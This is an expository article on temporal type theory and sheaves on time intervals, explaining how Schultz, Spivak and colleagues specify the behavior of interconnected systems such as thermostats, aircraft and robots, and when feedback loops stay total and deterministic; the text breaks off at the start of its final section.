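# Sheaves and Temporal Type Theory for Specifying the Behavior of Interconnected Systems

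## What does it mean to describe a system by its behavior over time?

Temporal type theory is a formal logic for proving that a system made of interacting parts will behave as its designers intend. The mathematicians Patrick Schultz and David Spivak developed it in the mid-2010s, after earlier work with Christina Vasilakopoulou, as part of a project on air traffic safety. The theory describes a system by what it can do rather than by what it consists of. For every length of time, it collects all the behaviors that can occur over a stretch of that length. These collections, together with rules for cutting behaviors into shorter ones and joining them into longer ones, form a sheaf.

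### Three parts and three promises

In *Temporal Type Theory*, Schultz and Spivak (2017) explain their goal with a thermostat, a furnace and a room. The thermostat senses the temperature and signals the furnace if the room is too cold. The furnace heats the air at a certain rate when it gets the signal. The room loses heat at no more than some maximum rate. From these guarantees about each component, they want to derive a guarantee about all three together, such as that the temperature stays within certain bounds.

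To illustrate such an argument with invented numbers, suppose the thermostat sends its signal within one minute of the temperature falling below 19°C, and keeps sending it until the room is back at 19°C. The furnace adds at least 1°C per minute while it receives the signal, and the room loses at most 0.6°C per minute. If the room starts above 19°C and then drops below it, the furnace comes on within a minute, and in that time the room cools by at most 0.6°C. The room then gains at least 0.4°C per minute until it is back at 19°C, so it never gets colder than 18.4°C. These three promises don't guarantee an upper limit, because they don't rule out the furnace running without a signal. An upper limit would require a further promise from the furnace's maker, and probably another about how much sunshine can heat the room.

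The 18.4 in this argument would stand whether the thermostat contained a metal strip or a microchip. In a talk on the approach, *Sheaf-theoretic analysis of networked dynamical systems*, Spivak (2017) described the principle as attending to "how systems act, not how they're made". The inside still matters to whoever designs the part. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that has a sensor, a controller and a motor, and must keep a safe distance from other objects. An engineer can open the sensor and find smaller components, then open each of those in turn, but at some point she has to take the properties of the parts as given. For example, she might assume that the sensor's reading never differs from the real distance by more than 5 centimeters.

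Properties of this kind limit what can happen without specifying how likely it is. Fong and Spivak illustrate the difference with a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic and hard to predict, but the set of positions and velocities it can have is completely understood.

An engineer needs all this when different suppliers make the parts and someone else has to put them together, but could do without it for three household parts. Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou (2016), in *Dynamical Systems and Sheaves*, point out that analyzing a composite system as a whole is often intractable, because its complexity generally grows exponentially with the number of subsystems. Ten parts with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Testing does not solve this problem. According to *Projected Impact of Compositional Verification on Current and Future Aviation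 Safety Risk*, an assessment of NASA research, tests on a prototype find errors when they are costly to fix and cannot cover every possible interaction. An analysis is compositional if engineers can carry it out on each part separately and then combine the results. When they replace one part, the analyses of the others remain valid.

Combining the results is hard because the teams rarely use the same kind of mathematics. *Abstraction, Composition and Contracts* (Speranzon, Spivak and Varadarajan, 2018) describes this problem as it arises in industry (Speranzon and Varadarajan worked at Honeywell Aerospace). One team models its subsystem with differential equations, another with automata, which jump between a finite number of states. Whoever integrates the subsystems must then choose a common framework for each case. That choice is often subjective and informal, which makes the work difficult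 to reuse.

### Clipping and joining a recording

A common framework needs a description of behavior that fits all the parts of a system. One example of a behavior is a sixty-second recording of a room's temperature. We can clip the recording to the stretch from second 30 to second 50, which gives a twenty-second recording. We can also join the original to another recording that continues from where it ends.

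A behavior type B assigns to every length of time ℓ a set B(ℓ), whose elements, called sections, are the behaviors that can occur over that length of time. If B(60) contains every continuous temperature curve over a minute, then a one-minute temperature recording is one section in B(60). Restricting a section means cutting it down to a shorter interval within the original one. The definition is broad enough that Schultz and Spivak count all possible movies as a behavior type, along with all possible boxing matches and everything an airplane can do.

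The exact version uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. A category has objects and arrows between them. When one arrow ends where another starts, the two compose into a single arrow. Each object also has an identity arrow, which does nothing. Here the objects are lengths of time, and an arrow is a way of placing a shorter window inside a longer one. If one arrow places a 5-second window 10 seconds into a 20-second window, and another places the 20-second window 30 seconds into a minute, their composite places the 5-second window 40 seconds into the minute.

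A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another and respects composition. A presheaf is a functor that maps each length to a set and each placement to a function between sets, with the direction reversed. For example, a placement of 20 seconds inside 60 gives a function, called restriction, from 60-second recordings to 20-second recordings. Respecting composition means that restricting a recording first to seconds 30–50 and then to seconds 40–45 gives the same result as restricting it directly to seconds 40–45.

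A presheaf lets us clip sections to shorter intervals, but it doesn't guarantee that we can join them into longer ones. In an example with lengths taken from Spivak's talk, x is a sixty-second recording, y is a twenty-second recording, and the last ten seconds of x coincide with the first ten of y, so the two sections match. A gluing of x and y is a seventy-second section that restricts to x over its first sixty seconds and to y over its last twenty. Schultz and colleagues require less overlap in their 2016 paper, where two sections match if the right endpoint of one agrees with the left endpoint of the other. Which sections have to glue therefore depends on which families of short intervals count as making up a longer one, a choice called a covering. For a given notion of covering, a presheaf is a sheaf if every matching family of sections has exactly one gluing.

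Continuous temperature curves pass this test, but a presheaf can fail it in two ways. First, there may be no gluing. Suppose B admits only recordings in which the temperature varies by at most 5 degrees. B then admits a recording that climbs from 16 to 20 and one that climbs from 20 to 24, but excludes the joined recording, which varies by 8 degrees. (Schultz and Spivak keep behavior types of this sort by changing what counts as a covering.) Second, there may be several gluings. Suppose every recording of a minute or more has a serial number, which it loses when clipped to less than a minute. Two seventy-second recordings with the same temperatures but different serial numbers then have identical forty-second clips, so no one can tell from the clips which recording they came from.

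### Ports, interfaces and the logic of a topos

A port is a place where a component exchanges a signal with its surroundings. An interface, in Spivak's definition, is a finite set of ports, each labeled with a behavior type. The thermostat has two ports. Its temperature port carries continuous curves, and its furnace port carries signals that jump between "on" and "off" and stay constant between jumps. The room and the thermostat share the temperature, so a wire joins their temperature ports, and both ports carry the same signal.

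The thermostat's behavior is then a relation between the signals on its two ports. This relation contains only the pairs of a temperature curve and an on-off signal in which "on" comes soon enough after it gets cold. The two signals can be of different mathematical kinds, so the approach avoids the trouble with differential equations and automata.

A map between sheaves turns each section of one behavior type into a section of another, over the same length of time, and it must agree with clipping. An example in Schultz and Spivak's book is the map from a movie to its soundtrack. Taking the sound from a clip of the movie gives the same result as clipping the soundtrack to the same interval. Two components share an environment when each has a map to the same behavior type, as when two singers hear the same drumbeat.

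All the sheaves for a given notion of covering, together with the maps between them, form a category called a topos. A topos is useful because it is enough like the category of ordinary sets to have its own logic. For sets, a property such as being odd is either true or false of each whole number, so it picks out a subset. Questions about behaviors can have more detailed answers. If we ask whether the temperature in a recording is above 19 degrees, the answer is the set of times at which it is. Schultz and Spivak call these "compliant when" questions.

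These finer answers require a constructive logic, in which a proof that something exists has to produce an example, and the classical law that either P or not-P holds is not generally available. In the thermostat example, when the temperature falls through 19 degrees, every stretch of time around the crossing, however short, includes moments when the temperature is above 19 and moments when it is not, so neither "above 19" nor its negation holds throughout. But anything a person proves in the logic is true of the sheaves, and the proof can treat them as if they were ordinary sets with elements. Schultz and Spivak suggest that undergraduates could prove sound theorems about behavior types without hearing the word "topos."

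### Where the approach came from

Describing a system by its possible signals predates the use of sheaves to do so. The control theorist Jan Willems had already made it the basis of what he called the behavioral approach. Willems (1987), in *Paradigms and Puzzles in Modelling Dynamical Systems*, defines a dynamical system as a triple (T, W, B). T is the time axis, a subset of the real numbers; W is the signal space, the set of values a signal can take; and B, the behavior, is the set of functions from T to W that the laws of the system allow. He deliberately left inputs and outputs out of the definition. When an engineer connects an electrical network to another impedance, it is not clear which quantity should be the input, or whether there should be one. Lynch (2023), in *Introduction to Introduction to Mathematical Systems Theory*, reports that many applied category theorists see Willems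 as one of their own, although he did not use category theory.

The signals in Willems' B run over the entire time axis, which Schultz and Spivak take to be the whole real line for the comparison. They instead record a set of behaviors for every finite interval, because nobody can observe an infinitely long behavior. A system can then have behaviors even if none of them lasts for all time. Their example is the differential equation f′ = 1 + f², whose solutions are shifted copies of the tangent function. Each solution goes to infinity within an interval of length π, so none covers the whole line. Willems' B would therefore be empty, but the behavior type has many sections over short intervals. A less artificial example is a model of wolves and deer. An ecologist may want to study only histories in which neither species dies out, and the model may reach a state from which every future ends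 in an extinction. A behavior type can include the history up to that point even though it has no acceptable continuation.

The use of intervals has a precedent in *State Categories and Response Functors* (Lawvere, 2024), a draft that F. William Lawvere circulated in May 1986 and that appeared only after his death. Lawvere treats the states of a physical system as the objects of a category and its processes as the arrows. A duration assigns a length of time to every process, and a process lasting t₀ + t₁ must split in exactly one way into a process lasting t₀ followed by one lasting t₁. Similarly, there is only one way to cut a one-minute recording at second 20. Schultz and colleagues use a theorem of Peter Johnstone's to show that categories with a duration in the nonnegative real numbers are equivalent to the sheaves on intervals in their own paper, and they credit Lawvere with studying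 the topos of these sheaves for similar purposes.

Topos Institute's *Case Study* describes how work on the US National Airspace System brought these ideas together. NASA's NextGen project aimed to double the number of planes in the sky while allowing one error per billion hours of flight. The manufacturers of the radars and of the collision avoidance systems had not consulted each other, and the safety of the whole system depended on not changing too much of it. Researchers at Honeywell approached Spivak, then at MIT, and the US government funded the work with a multimillion-dollar grant. The airspace was a demanding test because it mixes different kinds of behavior. An airplane's position roughly follows a differential equation, its collision avoidance system issues discrete commands such as "climb", and the pilot carries them out after a delay.

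Topos Institute, which counts the project among its successes, quotes a NASA assessment that the research "really changes the way one thinks about systems of systems". That praise is for a way of thinking, but the safety property that Schultz and Spivak went on to prove, which they describe as greatly simplified, concerns a single airplane that has to stay clear of the ground.

The project led to two main works. In a September 2016 paper, Schultz and colleagues take up a question from control theory, asking under what conditions a system of different types of components running together still responds to its inputs in one definite way, without getting stuck. The second work, a book manuscript finished in October 2017, develops a logic in which engineers could state and prove guarantees. Birkhäuser published it as Schultz and Spivak's *Temporal Type Theory* (2019). They hope that their logic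 can serve as a "big tent" for the many existing logics of time, and they give evidence for this but no proof. They also concede that it is "wildly undecidable", meaning that no algorithm can settle every statement in it, so proofs need human ingenuity or the help of more limited logics that a computer can check. For readers new to toposes, which the book assumes some knowledge of, the seventh chapter of Fong and Spivak's textbook covers the same ground more gently, with exercises.

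## How do sheaves on time intervals represent discrete, continuous and mixed behavior?

A room's temperature varies smoothly, a thermostat's signal switches on and off at any moment, and a digital controller acts only when its clock ticks. Schultz and colleagues describe all three with sheaves on one small category, Int. In their version of gluing, two sections, or stretches of behavior, join at a single instant. Whether they can join therefore depends on what a section of length zero records, which differs between kinds of behavior.

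### Lengths, placements and a single cut

The objects of Int are the nonnegative real numbers, which represent lengths of intervals. An arrow from ℓ′ to ℓ places an interval of length ℓ′ inside one of length ℓ. The arrow is a number p between 0 and ℓ − ℓ′, the delay before the shorter interval starts. So there is an arrow from 20 to 60 for every number from 0 to 40, and none from 60 to 20. Composing two arrows adds their delays, and the identity arrow is a delay of 0. The discrete version uses whole numbers instead of real numbers, so lengths and delays count ticks of a clock.

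The coverings in Int of an interval of length ℓ are the pairs [0, p] and [p, ℓ], for each p between 0 and ℓ. Two sections match if the right end of the first equals the left end of the second, where an "end" is a section's restriction to length zero. In a sheaf, matching sections have exactly one gluing, whose length is the sum of theirs.

This rule also covers overlapping recordings, because we can cut the shared part off the second recording and glue the rest to the end of the first. Uniqueness ensures that the result restricts to the whole second recording. We can divide an interval into any finite number of pieces by repeating the cut.

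### A discrete behavior type is a graph

Schultz and colleagues prove that the sheaves on discrete intervals are equivalent to directed graphs. A sheaf X gives a graph with vertex set X(0) and edge set X(1), where restricting an edge to its two ends gives the vertices where it starts and finishes. In the other direction, a graph gives a sheaf whose length-n sections are the graph's paths of n edges. Restriction takes part of a path, and gluing puts one path after another. The graph built from X keeps all the information in X, because we can cut any section of length n at every tick, and by the gluing condition the n pieces fit back together in exactly one way.

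For example, suppose a furnace controller ticks every ten seconds, and its graph has three vertices, "off", "igniting" and "burning", and five edges. From "off" it can stay off or start igniting, from "igniting" it can only go on to burning, and from "burning" it can keep burning or turn off. There are three sections of length 0, five of length 1, nine of length 2 and sixteen of length 3. One of the sixteen is off → igniting → burning → burning, and its restriction to the last two ticks is igniting → burning → burning. No section goes straight from "off" to "burning", because the graph has no edge between them in that direction.

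A graph can only limit what happens from one tick to the next. If the furnace must never burn for more than three ticks in a row, its designer has to split "burning" into several vertices, one for each number of ticks burned so far. A signal with no limits corresponds to a graph with an edge from every value to every value. Its sections of length n are lists of n + 1 values, so five ticks of sensor data contain six readings.

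### Curves and differential equations

In the simplest sheaf on continuous intervals, the sections of length ℓ are all the functions from [0, ℓ] to some set S, so the sections of length zero are the elements of S. Two functions match if the first ends at the value where the second begins. Continuous curves also form a sheaf, because joining two of them at a shared value gives another continuous curve.

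For smooth curves, a section of length zero has to include derivatives as well as a value. Suppose one recording shows an airplane flying level at 1,000 meters, and another shows it starting at 1,000 meters and climbing 10 meters every second. Each recording is smooth, but the joined curve has a corner. If a section of length zero were just an altitude, the two recordings would match but have no smooth gluing, so smooth curves would not form a sheaf. For curves that are n times continuously differentiable, Schultz and colleagues therefore define a section of length zero as an n-jet, which consists of a value and the first n derivatives. With n = 1, the level flight ends at (1000, 0) and the climb starts at (1000, 10), so the two no longer match.

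Another way to avoid corners is to glue sections only if they agree over a stretch of positive length, as *On local solutions to time-varying linear systems* (2026) does with a variant of Int. Smooth curves that agree over such a stretch have the same derivatives there, so they form a sheaf without jets. But under this rule a recording that ends at noon can't be joined to one that starts at noon.

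The same paper treats the derivative as a map of sheaves, since differentiating a clip gives the same result as clipping the derivative. This gives a short proof that the solutions of a linear differential equation form a sheaf. For example, the solutions of f′ + 2f = 0 are the curves that the map R(f) = f′ + 2f sends to zero. If two solutions match, they glue to a smooth curve e, and R(e) restricts to zero on both pieces. The zero curve does too, and gluings are unique, so R(e) must be zero and e is also a solution.

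When f is continuous, solutions of x′ = f(t, x) on [a, b] and [b, c] join into a single solution if they have the same value at b, because both then have the same slope there, f(b, x(b)). *A behavioural approach to port-controlled systems* (2024) adopts the intervals of Schultz and colleagues to capture this joining. Sheaves on an ordinary topological space don't capture it, because they use open sets, which must overlap to cover an interval.

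Schultz and colleagues also include differential equations with inputs. A section of length ℓ is then a pair of smooth curves, an input x and a state s, that satisfy ds/dt = f(x, s) throughout. For the room, x could be the heat coming from the furnace and s the temperature. Here f does not depend on clock time, because the intervals in Int have no fixed start time. An equation that does depend on clock time must first be rewritten, usually by adding the clock reading as another state variable that grows at a rate of 1.

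### A behavior with no continuation

The gluing condition applies to behaviors that already exist and does not guarantee that any of them can be extended to a longer interval. For example, the equation f′ = 1 + f² has solutions tan(t + c), which are defined on all of [0, ℓ] only if c lies strictly between −π/2 and π/2 − ℓ. At length 0 there is one section for every real number, but at length 3, c must lie in a range of width about 0.14.

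The solution that starts at 0 is tan(t), which reaches about 14.1 after 1.5 seconds. We can extend this section by 0.07 seconds, to a value above 1,200, but not by 0.08 seconds, because tan(t) grows without bound as t approaches π/2, which is about 1.5708. Every section of this solution can be extended slightly, but its total length never reaches π/2. A graph can have a simpler kind of dead end, a vertex with no outgoing edges.

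Such a dead end usually reflects a limitation of the model, since no real temperature goes to infinity, but the sheaf is still well defined. Being able to always continue is a separate condition on a component, and it matters once components are wired together.

### A clock inside continuous time

To connect a digital controller to a room, we need to turn its discrete sheaf X into a sheaf on continuous intervals. This requires deciding what the sections of length 1.5 should be, which is not obvious. Rounding down and using X(1), the single edges, fails because two sections of length 1.5 would glue into a section of length 3 with only two edges, while the controller goes through three edges in that time.

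An interval of length 1.5 can start anywhere between two ticks, so Schultz and colleagues also record its phase r, the time from the last tick to the start of the interval, where 0 ≤ r < 1. A section of length ℓ is then a phase r together with a path in X whose length is r + ℓ rounded up to a whole number. This is the shortest path that contains the whole interval.

In the paper's example, the phase is 2/3 and the length is 29/6. The interval starts 2/3 of the way through the first edge and ends at 2/3 + 29/6 = 5.5, so the section contains a path of six edges. Restricting the section to the interval from 2.5 to 4.5 along this path gives a section of length 2 with phase 0.5, the fractional part of 2.5. Its path is the part of the original from tick 2 to tick 5, which has three edges.

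Sections of length 1.5 now glue correctly. They contain two edges if the phase is at most 0.5 and three if it is more. If one section starts exactly on a tick and a second continues from it with phase 0.5, each contains two edges. The edge in progress at the cut belongs to both, so the glued section has three edges, as a section of length 3 starting on a tick should.

When several components use the same clock, their phases must agree. If we translate two controllers separately and then pair up their behaviors, one might tick half a second after the other. Schultz and colleagues solve this with a synchronizing sheaf, Sync. Its sections of every length are the phases, and restricting to a subinterval that starts p later adds p to the phase and drops the whole-number part. The phase moves like the hand of a watch that goes around once per tick. A synchronous sheaf is a sheaf on Int with a map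 to Sync, which gives each of its sections a phase. The controller's sections already have a phase, but the room's don't, so we pair every temperature recording with every possible phase. When we combine the components, we keep only combinations in which the phases agree.

This approach assumes that time passes at the same rate for every component. Schultz and colleagues note that modeling relativistic effects, or processes that run in parallel without interacting, would require a different formalism.

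### Resting at vertices and jumping along edges

A thermostat's signal can switch at any moment, so a phase doesn't describe it. Schultz and Spivak represent such behavior as a timed walk on a graph. A walk of length ℓ is a finite path with a positive duration for each vertex on it, and the durations add up to ℓ. The system rests at each vertex for its duration, then jumps instantly along an edge to the next.

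If we cut a walk at the exact moment of a jump, the two pieces have to agree about what happened at that moment. Speranzon and colleagues make this explicit with a construction on Int. They first add a "do nothing" loop at each vertex. A section of length zero is then an edge, either a real jump or one of these loops. A basic section of positive length consists of a stay at one vertex, with an edge leading in and an edge leading out. If we cut it in the middle of the stay, the edge at the cut is that vertex's loop. Two basic sections match if the edge out of the first is the edge into the second, and gluing finitely many of them produces a walk.

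The system can also move while it is at a vertex. Schultz and Spivak's general construction takes a behavior type of continuous behaviors and a collection of allowed jumps, each with a continuous behavior before it and another after it. It produces a hybrid sheaf, whose sections are continuous behaviors interrupted by finitely many jumps. For example, to require that the time between jumps stays between a and b, they include a timer in the continuous part, which reads 0 after each jump and must read between a and b just before the next one.

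The restriction to finitely many jumps excludes some familiar models. For example, an ideal ball whose bounces last 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, completes infinitely many bounces within 2 seconds. Every stretch that ends before 2 seconds is a section of a hybrid sheaf, but no section includes the whole sequence, so this is another behavior that cannot continue past a certain time.

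Schultz and Spivak also use timed walks to translate labeled transition systems, a standard model in computer science. Such a system has a set of states, a set of input tokens, and transitions from one state to another, each labeled with a token. The definition doesn't include timing, so Schultz and Spivak assume that tokens arrive at arbitrary moments and that each one triggers an instantaneous transition with that label. Between transitions, the system stays in one state. It continuously outputs its current state.

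The input is then a walk on a graph with a single vertex, which represents silence, and one edge for each token. In their example of length 10, the tokens are "climb!" and "level!":

| Silence before the token (seconds) | Token |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | climb! |
| 3.3 | level! |
| 0.1 | level! |
| 5.0 | climb! |
| 1.1 | none (the walk ends) |

Suppose the system has two states, "level" and "climb", each token leads to the state of the same name, and the system starts at "level". Its behavior is a walk on the graph of states. It stays at "level" for 0.5 seconds, at "climb" for 3.3, at "level" for 0.1, at "level" again for 5.0, and at "climb" for 1.1. The second "level!" takes it around a loop from "level" to itself. To recover the input from this walk, we collapse all the states into one vertex and replace each transition with its label. To get the output, we keep the states and replace each transition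 with the pair of states it connects.

### Events, samples and dates

For some components, only the events matter. *A Compositional Sheaf-Theoretic Framework for Event-Based Systems* (Zardini, Spivak and colleagues, 2021) defines an event stream of length ℓ as a finite set of times between 0 and ℓ, with a value attached to each. In the paper's example, a Swiss traffic light observed for 60 seconds changes from red to orange at 20 seconds, to green at 25, back to orange at 45 and to red at 50. Restricting a stream to a shorter interval keeps the events inside that interval, including any at its ends. A stream of length zero therefore contains either one event or none.

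Zardini and colleagues use event streams for robots, whose sensors and software have to exchange signals with a continuous world. A sampler turns a continuous signal into events by reading it at regular intervals. A reconstructor turns events back into a signal by holding the last value until the next event. Its output jumps, so it belongs to the sheaf of all functions rather than the sheaf of continuous ones. Another kind of sampler sends an event whenever the signal has moved by a fixed amount since the last event. The signal's rate of change must then be limited, or there might be infinitely many events. If a temperature changes by at most 0.1 degrees per second and the sampler reports every change of 0.5 degrees, the events are at least five seconds apart.

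The regular sampler needs a clock, which Zardini and colleagues define as a set of evenly spaced ticks. They introduce it as a presheaf, and it is not a sheaf. With a one-second clock, two 0.6-second stretches without a tick match where they meet, but joining them would give 1.2 seconds without a tick, which the clock does not allow. The sampler is supposed to consist of sheaves, so the definition needs a repair. Sync provides one, because a phase determines when the next tick is due even on an interval too short to contain it.

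Dates matter in public health because a policy may start on a particular day. *Temporal sheaf theory for reconciling temporal complexity within public health modeling* (Niu, Osgood and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rule of cutting at one point but uses dated intervals. The interval from Monday to Tuesday is a different object from the interval from Tuesday to Wednesday, so the behaviors possible over each can differ. Discrete sheaves still correspond to graphs, but every vertex has a date, and every edge leads from one date to the next.

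Niu and colleagues interpret a section over an interval as something that persists throughout it, such as a patient who has a condition the whole time. They also study the reverse construction, a cosheaf, which collects everything that exists at some time during an interval. To combine Monday–Tuesday with Tuesday–Wednesday, it adds the two collections but counts whatever is present on Tuesday only once. A patient who is in a hospital on Monday and Wednesday but not on Tuesday would therefore count twice. They apply the method to conditions that never go away, such as diabetes and dementia, so this double counting doesn't arise.

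Niu and colleagues' logic has five truth values over the interval from one date to the next. A statement can be true throughout, true at neither date, true at only the first, or true at only the second. It can also be true at both dates but not in between, as "the patient is in the hospital" would be if the patient went home and was readmitted the next day. They compute examples like these in Catlab.jl, a software package for category theory. The package can't represent their infinite timeline, so the code covers a finite part of it, and they haven't yet implemented "for all" and "there exists".

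## How are machines wired together, and when does feedback keep them well defined?

Once a room's temperature and a thermostat's signal are both sheaves on Int, a component can have one as its input and the other as its output. Schultz and colleagues call such a component a machine, and they give a single rule for connecting machines in any arrangement to form another machine. If the arrangement contains a loop, so that an output travels back to the component that produced it, the resulting machine can have many possible futures, or none, even if each component alone has exactly one.

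### A state sheaf with two maps

A machine consists of an input sheaf A, an output sheaf B, a state sheaf S, and two maps out of S:

A ← S → B

A section of S is one possible internal history of the component over some interval. The input map pⁱ takes this history to the signal the component received during the interval, and the output map pᵒ takes it to the signal the component sent out. If the component has several input ports, A is the product of their behavior types, so a section of A contains one signal for each port.

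The room's sections already have this form, since each pairs a heat curve x with a temperature curve s. The input map keeps x and the output map keeps s. Many sections have the same heat curve, because the room can start at different temperatures.

This definition doesn't require the input to cause the output, and we could swap A and B and still have a machine. The input and output can even be unrelated, as in the machine whose state sheaf is A × B, which contains every pair of signals. At the other extreme, any map of sheaves f from A to B gives a machine whose state is its input and whose output is f applied to that input. One example is an idealized NOT gate, which instantly turns "on" into "off" and "off" into "on".

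### Connected ports carry the same signal

A wiring diagram shows inner boxes inside an outer box. It gives every input port of an inner box exactly one source, either an output port of an inner box or an input port of the outer box. It also connects each output port of the outer box to one inner output port. A wire can split, and an output can go unused, but both ends of a wire must have the same behavior type.

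To compute the composite, we first place the inner machines side by side and treat them as one machine, whose state s consists of a state for each component. Let y be the signals that come in from outside. The diagram gives a function φ that takes y and the components' outputs and delivers a signal to each inner input port. The composite's state sheaf T is then

T(ℓ) = {(s, y) : pⁱ(s) = φ(y, pᵒ(s))},

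where s and y both have length ℓ. In words, a state of the composite is a state of each component together with outside input, such that connected ports carry the same signal. The composite's input map keeps y, and its output map keeps whatever the diagram sends outside.

Suppose the only outside input to the thermostat, furnace and room is the outdoor temperature. A ten-minute section of the composite then consists of ten minutes of outdoor temperature and a ten-minute history of each part. The thermostat must read the same temperature curve that the room produces, and the furnace must receive the same signal that the thermostat sends. Any set of histories that meets these conditions is a behavior of the whole system.

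Speranzon and colleagues describe the formula as "fully associative", which means we can group the components however we like. We could combine the thermostat and the furnace into a heating unit and then connect it to the room, or we could start with the furnace and the room. Either way, the result has a state for each of the three parts and the same conditions on the wires. A supplier can therefore deliver the heating unit as a single machine, and an engineer who wants to look inside can replace it with a wiring diagram of the thermostat and furnace.

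### Total and deterministic input maps

We want a component's current state and its input over the next few seconds to determine exactly one way for the state to continue. To express this precisely, Schultz and colleagues define the ε-extension of a sheaf A, written Ext_ε(A). Its sections of length ℓ are the sections of A of length ℓ + ε, so each has an extra ε seconds at the end.

Take a state s₀ of length zero and an input a of length ε that starts with the input value of s₀. A continuation is a section of S of length ε that starts at s₀ and has a as its input. The input map is total if, for every ε > 0, every such pair (s₀, a) has at least one continuation, and deterministic if every pair has at most one. Ext_ε(S) maps to the sheaf of all pairs of a state and an input that lasts ε longer. Equivalently, the input map is total if this map is surjective for every ε > 0, and deterministic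 if it is injective for every ε > 0.

We only need to check short continuations, up to some fixed length δ > 0, because we can cut any longer input into pieces of length δ and a remainder, continue the state over one piece at a time, and glue the results. But δ has to be the same for every state. The equation f′ = 1 + f² fails this test, because a solution can continue for about 0.1 seconds from the value 10 but only about 0.001 seconds from 1,000.

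### An identity machine in a loop

Schultz and colleagues use the identity machine to show that feedback does not preserve these two conditions. The machine's output always equals its input, and its state is that same signal. The input map is total and deterministic because each input corresponds to exactly one state.

Take an identity machine, whose output always equals its input, and let its signals be all functions of time with values 1 and 2. Suppose we connect its only output to its only input. The composition formula keeps the behaviors in which the input equals the output, which for this machine is all of them. A signal that starts at 1 can therefore take either value at any later time. If it could change only at the ticks of a clock, there would be two possible futures after one tick and 1,024 after ten. In continuous time there are infinitely many, so the composite is not deterministic.

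The other example uses a signal that behaves like a stopwatch running from 0 to 1 second, with no behavior after that. Its sections of length 0.3 are the 0.3-second stretches that fit between 0 and 1, and it has no sections longer than a second. An identity machine for this signal has a total input map, since totality only requires a continuation for inputs that exist. After we close the loop, the machine has no outside input that could run out, so totality requires it to continue for any length of time. A loop whose stopwatch reads 0.7 has one continuation of length 0.3 and none of length 0.4, so the composite is not total.

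A NOT gate whose output is wired back to its input has no states at all, even of length zero, because its signal would have to be "on" whenever it is "off". It still counts as both total and deterministic by the definitions above, since no state lacks a continuation or has two. Totality therefore guarantees only that a system can keep going once it has started, and whoever assembles the system has to check separately that the components have starting states that agree with each other.

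### Output that is fixed ahead of time

All of these loops fail because the output responds to the input instantly. The remedy is a condition on the output map. A machine is ε-inertial if its state over an interval fixes its output for ε seconds beyond the end. Formally, there must be a map from S to Ext_ε(B) that takes a state section of length ℓ to an output of length ℓ + ε whose first ℓ seconds are the machine's actual output.

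Like every map of sheaves, this map agrees with clipping, so its predictions are always correct. If we clip a state section of length ℓ + ε to its first ℓ seconds, the prediction from the clip has length ℓ + ε. It must equal the first ℓ + ε seconds of the prediction from the whole section, which are the actual output.

A machine is inertial if it is ε-inertial for some ε > 0. Schultz and colleagues call a machine total if its input map is total and its output map is inertial, and deterministic if its input map is deterministic and its output map is inertial. The identity machine on functions with values 1 and 2 is not inertial, because its output over the next ε seconds depends on input that has yet to arrive. Wiring diagrams have no wires running straight from an outer input to an outer output, because such a wire would act as an identity machine.

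The simplest machine that qualifies is the delay box, which outputs its input ε seconds later. Its state sheaf is Ext_ε(B), so a state section of length ℓ is a signal of length ℓ + ε. The output is the first ℓ seconds of this signal and the input is the last ℓ seconds. At any instant, the state is the ε seconds of signal that have come in but not yet gone out, so the output for the next ε seconds is already fixed. New input starts with the value at which the stored signal ends, so by the gluing condition the two join in exactly one way. This makes the delay box both total and deterministic.

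### A one-second delay wired to itself

Let ε be one second, and connect the delay box's output to its own input. The composition formula gives

T(ℓ) = {e in B(ℓ + 1) : the first ℓ seconds of e equal the last ℓ seconds}.

If B consists of functions of time, the condition is that e(t) = e(t + 1) for every t from 0 to ℓ, so the composite's behaviors are the signals that repeat every second.

At length zero, the state is a one-second signal that starts and ends at the same value. For example, a temperature might rise from 19 to 20 degrees in the first half second and fall back to 19 in the next. The section of length 2.5 that starts from this state is a signal of length 3.5, which rises and falls this way three times and then rises to 20 again. It is the only section of that length that starts from this state, because the first second determines the rest. The loop has infinitely many possible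 states, and each one has exactly one section of any given length that starts from it.

If we shorten the delay to a tenth of a second, the signal has to repeat every tenth of a second. With no delay, the condition becomes e(t) = e(t), which holds for every signal, and we are back to the identity machine. The NOT gate also becomes well behaved if we add a one-second delay to its loop. Then e(t + 1) must be the opposite of e(t), so each second of the signal is the inverse of the one before, and the signal repeats every two seconds.

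### Why the conditions survive every wiring

Schultz and colleagues prove that if all the machines in a wiring diagram are inertial, so is their composite. If they are all total, so is the composite, and the same holds for determinism. These results apply to every diagram, including those with many nested loops.

The proof moves the whole system forward by a small step. Each component's present state fixes its output for some time ahead, and we take ε to be the shortest of these times. Given the present state of the composite and the outside input for the next ε seconds, we therefore know what every component will output during that time. Every inner input port receives either one of these outputs or a signal from outside, so every component's input is fixed as well. If the components are total, each has at least one continuation with that input, and if they are deterministic, each has at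 most one. The outputs of these continuations are the ones we predicted, so connected ports still carry the same signal, and the continuations together form a continuation of the composite.

We can then repeat the step from the new state. Because ε is the same every time, the steps cannot shrink and accumulate before some finite time, the way the bounces of an ideal ball do. The paper makes this argument with a diagram of sheaves. The composite is total exactly when a certain map is surjective, and the diagram shows that this map is a pullback of the corresponding map for the components. In a topos, pullbacks preserve both surjectivity and injectivity.

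The size of ε doesn't matter for this proof, so a model can satisfy the conditions with a delay so short that an engineer would normally ignore it. Zardini, Spivak and colleagues (2020) use such a delay to model a camera-steered robot in *A Compositional Sheaf-Theoretic Framework for Event-Based Systems (Extended Version)*. The camera reports changes in brightness, a regulator turns these reports into steering commands, and the robot's body turns, which changes the camera's view. They add a single delay box to this loop so that the closed system is total and deterministic.

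One delay is enough for the loop because we can group its components freely. Machines in a row cause no trouble even if they respond instantly, provided their input maps are total and deterministic. If the row ends with a delay box, the whole row is a total, deterministic and inertial machine, so we can safely connect its output to its input.

Speranzon and colleagues make a similar simplification in their model of aircraft collision avoidance. They treat the pilot's reaction time as negligible, so the pilot instantly maps a command to an angle of the aircraft's elevator. Such a pilot is not inertial, so the closure results can apply only if something else in each loop supplies a delay. They note that their framework can also include the pilot's delay.

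### Loops that work without inertia

Schultz and colleagues point out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A composite can be total and deterministic even if its components are not.

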